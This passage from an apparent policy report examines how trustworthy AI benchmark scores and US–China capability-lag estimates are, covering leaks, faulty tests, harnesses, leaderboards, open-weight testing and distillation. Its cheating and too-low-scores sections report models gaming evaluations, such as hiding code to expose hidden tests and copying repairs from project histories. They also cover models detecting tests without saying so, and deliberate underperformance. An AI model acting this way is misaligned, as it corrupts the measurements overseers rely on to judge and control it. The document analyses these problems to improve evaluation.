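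*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which came out two months later, reports a worse situation. Across 20 benchmarks, some base models (those that have had only the first stage of training) could produce complete test questions and reference answers that they had not been shown during the test. When the researchers gave no credit for those questions, some scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. This correction is harsh, since a model may be able to solve a question that it also remembers. The two papers may also describe different situations. The first relies on older tests, such as the school mathematics set GSM8K, which every developer has had years to absorb, and the second is about recent releases. If scores are inflated uniformly, a state can still measure the gap between its own laboratories and a rival's, but it will be wrong about whether the rival has reached a particular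 level of ability.

### Faulty tasks

OpenAI's engineers found that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks were also defective. At least six experienced programmers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4 percent of these had serious flaws. In 35.5 percent, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. One test looked for a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

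The 59.4 percent amounts to 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. A perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would therefore struggle to score much above 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 81 percent. Tests like these should lower every model's score, but they favor a model that saw the original repair in training, because it can reproduce the name the test expects. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training.

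OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and some months later audited that as well. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models' pass rate on the set's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark, and programmers working separately put the number at 249, or 34.1 percent. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who had independently audited the full set, estimates that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

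Some of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro have tests that are too lax, so an incomplete repair passes. The programmers considered this the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks. Broken tasks can therefore raise a model's score as well as lower it, and the scores support this. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 percent must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. A lead of two or three points on such a test is very weak evidence of which model is the better programmer.

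Benchmarks of hard mathematics can also contain errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, its research-level mathematics benchmark, that fixed errors in 42 percent of the problems.

### The harness

On September 3, 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting, and the score depends on how many moves it needs compared with human players.

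ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. Under the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. Under the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the record when it grew too long. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With its reasoning effort set to "none," Astra scored 96.7 percent under the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its score at maximum effort under the Standard harness. The 99.9 percent run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

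OpenAI had argued for such a change in July, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent. The company had an obvious interest in this result, and the article ends by recommending OpenAI's own programming interface, but ARC Prize's later test of Astra found a similar effect.

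OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score." TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW itself, compared that figure with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, still a very large improvement for models released a few months apart.

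Both of Astra's scores are accurate, but they suit different purposes. The Standard harness is better for ranking companies because it is the same for all of them. A government that wants to know what a rival's model can do when its developer runs it should prefer the higher score, since the developer will use the best harness it has. A foreign tester with a generic harness can therefore badly underestimate a model, even if nobody is trying to deceive the tester.

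### The best of many tries

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that rates models by visitors' votes. Each visitor compares answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies could enter many unpublished variants of a model and publish only the highest-rated one. Meta had 27 variants on the board in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google had 10 in the first three months of that year.

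To measure how much this helped, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy got a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model got ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Part of the gain is luck. The margin of error on the identical copies was about 21 points either way, which implies a typical error of about 11. If a company enters several equally good variants and keeps the highest rating, that rating will exceed the true one by about 6 points on average with 2 variants, 17 with 10 and 22 with 27. The gain is larger when the variants differ in quality. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The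 paper acknowledges that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the same leaderboard.

Picking the strongest variant misleads outsiders more when the company then releases a different one, as Meta did with Llama 4. The version that had placed near the top of the leaderboard was a customized one, which Meta said it had tuned for conversation. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the version was customized, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. They changed their rules and added the released version, which came in 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

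The problem apparently went beyond the leaderboard. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun says he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models by then, so he may have known this only second-hand. Outsiders caught the leaderboard discrepancy within days because Meta had published the model's weights and anyone could run it. They could not have done the same with a model its developer kept private.

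### Cheating during the test

Models now distort scores too, by cheating on tests. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in the summer of 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer.

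METR (2026) calculated Sol's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, in three ways:

| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | more than 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress, and it depends entirely on the scoring rule. Each rule is flawed. Counting cheating as failure penalizes a model that might have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success rewards the model for breaking into the answer key. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its longest tasks, which matter most for a strong model. The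 resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So an independent tester with direct access to the model still relied partly on the developer's own results. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review and approve its report, though it says the review didn't change its conclusions.

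Cheating also inflates ordinary coding scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ratings firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own edit histories. The fullest measurement comes from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, and is reported in Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the repair in the project's history or on the web in 63 percent of the tasks it solved at its highest setting. When Cursor blocked both, the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. If the block was complete, Opus could have solved about three-quarters of the looked-up tasks without looking up the repair. This suggests that the amount of cheating is a poor guide to how much a score is inflated.

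Unlike contamination that affects all models equally, cheating distorts comparisons between developers, because some models cheat much more often than others. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, built a benchmark that measures cheating. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating probability of 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 75 percent for both Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78 percent for Grok. In a separate project, the security company Gray Swan measured a similar behavior and found rates from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. An American analyst who took benchmark scores at face value would therefore be more likely to overrate DeepSeek than Opus 5.5. The rates also depend on how the task is worded. Mantas Mazeika, one of the CAIS benchmark's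 creators, says a plain instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduces cheating.

### Scores that are too low

A score can also understate what a model can do. A strict test or a plain harness does this by accident. It can also happen because the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently than it would in use. METR saw Sol reason a good deal about the test environment. Test detection is mainly a problem for tests of conduct, since the model may behave better than it otherwise would, but it could affect tests of ability too.

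Testers rely on what a model writes while it reasons to tell whether it has noticed that it is being tested. A model that seldom mentions being in a test may not have noticed, or it may have noticed without writing so. METR concludes that if a future model misbehaves much less in tests, it could be because the model has learned to avoid detection, and that testers could find out only with deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI gave METR Sol's raw reasoning, but a rival government would not receive it.

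Developers and states can also hold scores down deliberately. In one respect this is easier than inflating them, because a model needs no extra ability to fail a task on purpose. A low score looks much the same whether the model failed deliberately or could not do the task. Such cases would also be hard to document, so the mostly upward distortions measured here show little about how common deliberate understatement is.

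Benchmark scores can be distorted upward or downward, depending on who benefits. A company selling a model wants high scores, but it may prefer a lower one on a test of dangerous abilities, where a high result can lead to expensive safeguards or a delayed release. A state may want to appear behind its rival to avoid sabotage or tighter limits on the chips it can buy. It has reason to appear ahead if it wants to persuade its rival that those limits have failed and should be lifted.

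Companies publish most benchmark scores, and a Chinese developer that sells its models abroad wants customers as much as an American one does. If its government made it publish falsely low scores to look weak, it would lose sales. Having it keep its best model private would cost less and attract less suspicion, so missing scores are a bigger worry than falsely low ones.

### What repairs the signal, and how soon it wears out

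Keeping the questions secret is the most direct remedy for leaks. OpenAI now favors tests whose tasks experts write privately, though it concedes that these take more resources. Secrecy also has limits, because the test's owner has to send the questions to the developer's computers if the model runs only there. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath problems and had access to most of them, as Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025.

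When an outside group runs every model through one harness and publishes every result, a company can no longer choose the harness or which result to show. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports such runs on the 484 of 500 problems that work on its own computers. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the center first checked its setup by reproducing OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.4. Rerunning a benchmark cannot fix leaked questions or faulty tests, and Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed."

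*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail showing the results of any audits, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would help a foreign analyst most, because the difference between the two scores gives a rough estimate of the error.

Even a sound test wears out when the best models approach full marks, which researchers call saturation. It now happens within months:

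| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (its hardest problems) | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9%, September 2026 | under 6 months |

The FrontierMath figures are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI corrected the test problems between measurements. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that saturation and contamination compound each other, because leaks spoil some questions and most of the rest become too easy to separate good models from better ones. Much of the useful information then comes from the few questions that are still hard and have not leaked.

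Epoch AI's Capabilities Index tries to get around this by combining many benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI fits all of these numbers at once, so models that took both an old test and a newer, harder one put the two tests on the same scale. Saturated tests are of little use because the curve is steepest at a score of 50 percent and nearly flat at 98 percent. A one-point error at 98 percent shifts the estimate of capability about 13 times as far as the same error at 50 percent.

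On this index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a 3-point error equals about two and a half months of progress.

Combining benchmarks into an index reduces errors that are independent. If 25 benchmarks each have an independent error of 10 points, their average is off by about 2, but if contamination has raised all 25 scores by 10 points, the average is still 10 points too high. A developer whose models cheat on every test, or that trains on every public question, would keep most of its advantage in the index.

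## Testing a rival's released model

A government that doubts a foreign company's published scores can run its own tests on the company's model. How much it learns depends on how the company released the model. The strongest American models are closed, meaning they run only on computers their developers control, and customers pay to send them questions. Three of the leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (listed in Hong Kong as Zhipu), publish the weights of most of their models. Anyone can download these open-weight models and run them in private.

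### What a tester can do with open weights

The tester first loads the weights onto chips it controls. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing office, does this with Chinese models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how CAISI copied the weights to its own cloud servers and never contacted Z.ai's service, so the company could not see the questions or affect the answers. CAISI then reproduced two scores that Z.ai had reported, to make sure it had set the model up properly. Small choices at this stage can change the results. CAISI ran a compressed version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to give its own customers that version. For mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai; scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

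Testers who run a released model on their own computers can keep their questions secret, so developers cannot train on them. CAISI wrote one such test, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language. Testers can also try dangerous work that a paid service might block. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from October 2026 in which Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

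A rival also wants to know what a model costs to run, since the cost determines how many copies a given stock of chips can support. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, the difference ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, which a company can set below its costs to win customers. Testers who have the weights can avoid that problem by timing the model on their own chips.

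The file shows the model's size and design as well. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights but uses only 40 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. By a common rule of thumb, the first stage of training takes about six calculations per active weight for each token of training text. Z.ai has not said how much text it used, but 20 to 40 trillion tokens would mean this stage took between 4.8 × 10^24 and 9.6 × 10^24 calculations. Outsiders can rarely make such a close estimate for a closed model. Epoch AI rates its estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 9.7 × 10^24 calculations, as "likely." It calls its figure for GPT-5, whose size OpenAI keeps secret, "speculative," and it gives none for Claude Opus 4.6.

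The tester can also train the model further to see what it could reach. Z.ai's own releases suggest how much a model may improve this way. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a company blog post, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, two months after GLM-5.2. Z.ai stated that both had the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training," the later stages of training. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore had the raw material for GLM-5.3, though probably not Z.ai's skill in improving it. Government testers have published nothing so ambitious. CAISI left the models' built-in refusals in place. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, states that the institute made no special effort to bring out the models' best performance and so probably underestimates them slightly. The published results are therefore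 minimum estimates of what the models can do, even though their weights are open.

### What a paid service conceals

When a tester buys access to a model, the developer can see every question. The developer can also ban the account, filter out requests about hacking or biology, change the model without notice or withdraw it. The developer usually keeps the model's size secret and may hide its raw reasoning.

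American and British testers could run only a selection of tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 because of how the company hosted it, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had begun offering the model on July 16 but did not plan to publish the weights until later that month. The testers based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which contains 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model scores according to how far it gets toward taking control. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choosing, which the best American models reached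 on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Because this evidence was thin, the testers gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error than any other model. Their results for GLM-5.2 suggest that even the margins on fuller tests may be too narrow. On July 8, CAISI put GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score at 21.4 percent, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, the joint assessment put it at 24 percent.

The testers also gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once, while two American models completed it six and seven times out of ten. An attacker can partly make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 61 percent chance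 of at least one success in nine tries. The simulation has no active defenders, but on a real network failed attempts may alert defenders, so repetition would work less well.

### What the American tests found

CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025, when it found that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November 2025, it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far. In an evaluation published in May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged American models by about eight months, while DeepSeek's own benchmarks implied a lag of about two months.

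CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. Some of its results show where the disagreement comes from:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond, public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025, public) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Programming (SWE-bench Verified, public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Programming (PortBench, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
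| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, partly private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond, public) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek's model is close to Opus 4.6 or ahead of it on the well-known public tests and 14 to 17 points behind it on the others. CAISI combines the scores much as Epoch AI's index does, by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. It would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

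An American agency measuring a Chinese rival has an interest in the result, and nobody outside the agency can rerun PortBench while it is private. CAISI reduces the risk of bias by choosing its benchmarks before it sees the results, which DeepSeek had no reason to do. The choice still matters a great deal, because three of the nine benchmarks are high school mathematics contests on which every model in the comparison scored 90 percent or more, so most of the measured gap comes from the other six. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. Its statistical method assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally well, while Epoch AI's more complex index lets this vary between questions.

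Delays in publishing results have been a weakness too. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months while officials hesitated. The assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after the model's launch.

CAISI found a smaller lag for GLM-5.2, which came out on June 16. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had said the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both newer and stronger than 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent on PortBench, well below the 60 percent of Opus 4.6.

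### Turning scores into months

Policymakers have started to rely on these lags. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that American companies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes meeting people in Washington who wanted a longer lead but could not say how long would be enough.

The simplest way to estimate how far a Chinese model lags is to count the time between its release and the date an American model first reached the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the index of the ratings firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 had the same score as GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier. This method needs a rule for deciding when two models count as equal, because every score has some error.

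Epoch AI uses a lenient rule to decide when an open model has caught up with a closed one. It resamples its benchmark scores many times, recalculates its index each time, and requires the open model to beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the resamples. Measured this way for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, the lag averages four months. It grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score outright.

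Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, illustrates the difference. It scored 151.6 on the index, below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached on November 18, so by the strict rule Kimi was at least five months behind. But that gap is small enough that it could be due to chance, and so is the gap between Kimi and GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2 and led until Claude Opus 4.6 came out on February 5. If Epoch AI's rule treats GPT-5.2 Pro as level with Kimi and Opus 4.6 as better, the lag on April 20 falls to two and a half months.

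Epoch AI also reports the average lag in points, which is 8. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, American companies need seven months to gain 8 points. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain them between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An analyst could therefore correctly describe the same gap as four, six, seven or eight and a half months.

The UK institute studied only hacking, using 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, a lag of four months, and Opus 4.5 on the networks, a lag of nearly seven months. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. In 2025 it measured lags of 6 to 10 months, so the gap has narrowed.

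| Source | Chinese model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | nine benchmarks, five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | nine benchmarks, four fields | about 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | best open model, January to May 2026 | capabilities index | 4 months (6 by the strict rule) |
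| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

For GLM-5.2 alone, estimates of the gap range from 3.4 to 7 months. CAISI's higher figures are partly due to its private tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and because the leading closed laboratories release their models some time after building them.

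A lag also grows by a day each day until the next Chinese release and then drops. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July but ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Mozilla's September estimate of a lag of three to six months and suggests that the gap could reach nine months.

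### Distillation and borrowed ability

Part of a Chinese model's score may come from distillation, or training on an American model's outputs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had some evidence DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through network addresses and other technical data. The Korea Times reported that on September 8 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation.

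Several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its 2025 paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its base model had been trained on web pages, some of which may contain AI-written text. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results is that the company is very good at its work, having developed this line of models since 2021.

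The public evidence shows only that copying took place, and it comes from companies that compete with the accused. Even if Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges is right, it is hard to say how much ability they transferred. At an average of 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.1% of a 30-trillion-token training set. But developers use far less data in post-training, where good examples of reasoning are especially valuable, so 32 billion tokens could matter a great deal there. Z.ai's statement that all of GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training is therefore compatible with either explanation.

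Test results also don't settle whether a model was trained on a rival's answers. A model that does well on public benchmarks and poorly on private ones may have learned from a rival's answers, or its developer may have trained hard for the public benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible, since the public versions of American models block many hacking requests and so offer less to copy. By CAISI's measure, however, GLM-5.2 was closer to the American frontier in hacking than overall, the opposite of what this theory would predict.

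An observer judging how dangerous a rival's model is now can ignore distillation, because copied ability works as well as ability developed independently. A forecast of the rival's progress has to account for it, because a developer that depends on copying will slow down if it loses access. Anthropic tightened its defenses in October, and hidden reasoning makes American models harder to copy. Tom's Hardware expects this to widen the gap, but the United States also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. If the gap does grow, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the defenses against copying or the chip rules caused it.

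### What each country can see of the other

American companies publish some weights, but not those of their best models. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, and the closed GPT-5 two days later. They score 140.8 and 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, a gap of about eight months at the recent pace of progress. Chinese analysts therefore have to study the best American models through paid services, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers in China. Developers that get around this restriction to distill a model also learn much about what it can do, so American defenses against distillation reduce what China can measure.

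US officials at CAISI tested the American models' hacking ability with the developers' filters switched off, but the public versions have them on. A Chinese laboratory that ran the same tests on the public versions would probably find a smaller American lead than CAISI did.

American testers can examine a Chinese model thoroughly only after its developer has released the weights, and not every Chinese company does this for its best models. Alibaba has offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as services. In April 2026 this made little difference to the estimates, because a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 151.6 scored by the open-weight Kimi K2.6. It would matter more if a closed Chinese model moved well ahead of the open ones.

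Some Chinese developers also became more cautious about open release in 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Its license requires some companies with revenue above $10 billion to pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially, according to noze's blog post *GLM-5.3*. TechInformed notes that Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 before releasing the weights under a custom license. Neither the licenses nor the delays would stop a foreign government from downloading the weights and testing them after release. During a delay, the government could test only the paid service, as it could for a couple of weeks with Kimi K3. If a company never published the weights, the government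 would have only the paid service to test.

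## Papers, staff moves and leaks

Testers who run a rival's model learn what it can do, but not much about how its developer built it. A government that wants to forecast the next model also needs to know the developer's methods. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organization RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call these methods algorithmic insights, and think some give their owner an advantage for only weeks and others for years. How long an insight stays inside one company depends on what the company publishes, who leaves it and who spies on it.

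### What developers publish

OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 disclosed nearly everything about the model except the weights themselves. It said the model had 175 billion weights and had trained on 300 billion tokens, and it listed five collections of text with each one's share of the training. The rule of six calculations per weight per token gives a total of 3.15 × 10^23 calculations, close to OpenAI's own figure of 3.14 × 10^23, so outsiders could check the paper's numbers against each other. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware, compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

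The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities began in 2023, measures how far this secrecy extends. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company states how much compute its final training run used. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

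Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of 40.7, down from 58 in 2024. That exaggerates the decline, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made several of the others stricter. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, is better evidence that companies are disclosing less, because it disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves fell from 74 to 30 percent.

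The table gives the total scores of eight companies and the share of indicators each met in the two areas that matter most to a foreign analyst. Some of the total scores come from AIGazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops*.

| Company | Total out of 100 | Compute | Model information |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 0% | 25% |
| Google | 41 | 11% | 0% |
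| OpenAI | 35 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 44% | 75% |
| Meta | 31 | 22% | 75% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 11% | 75% |
| xAI | 14 | 11% | 0% |

OpenAI scores higher overall than DeepSeek because the index also rewards companies for publishing usage policies, safety measures and the like. OpenAI met none of the indicators on compute or on the model itself. DeepSeek disclosed how long its final training run took, what hardware it used, who provided that hardware and how it divided its compute among teams. Wan and colleagues note that the models thought to have used the most compute come from the developers that disclose the least about it. IBM can be open partly because its models are far from the frontier.

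DeepSeek's technical reports go into more detail than the index captures. Its December 2024 report on V3 gave 37 billion active weights, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The run would have taken 57 days on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek said it used. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, it would have cost $5.6 million, which alarmed American investors in January 2025. The report said this figure left out earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times as much. Both figures may be right, since the first covers rent for a single run and the second covers all the company's servers.

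A developer's announcements can reveal more than it intended. In June 2026, the Chinese delivery company Meituan announced that it had trained a model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 35 trillion tokens, using over 50,000 Chinese-made chips. It did not name the chips, but it had mentioned that each had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, used this to rule out Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and its newer 950 series. Cunningham concluded that the chips were probably Huawei's older 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or something similar from another Chinese maker. Cunningham also estimated that the run took about 33 days, which Meituan hadn't disclosed.

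He could infer less about Kimi K3 because Moonshot has not said how much text it used to train the model. He assumed Meituan's figure of 35 trillion tokens and estimated that training took 2.4 × 10^25 calculations. If Moonshot used twice as much text, the estimate is half what it should be.

Even a detailed paper does not always give rivals enough to reproduce the work. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, cite an earlier attempt to reproduce published AI experiments, which succeeded with six of seven papers that shared both code and data but only five of 15 that shared data alone. The samples are tiny, but the gap is wide. In the Transparency Index, IBM was the only company that had released code outsiders could use to train its model. DeepSeek's results are among the harder ones to reproduce because its reports come without the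 training data, though a rival that downloads the weights can check the result.

The rest of the field has become more open. Coakley and colleagues found that, across 56,800 papers at five leading conferences, the share of empirical papers with open code and open data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. But counting open papers would give an observer a misleading picture of the frontier, because most progress there happens inside a few companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of papers with industry funding has fallen by 14 percent since 2020.

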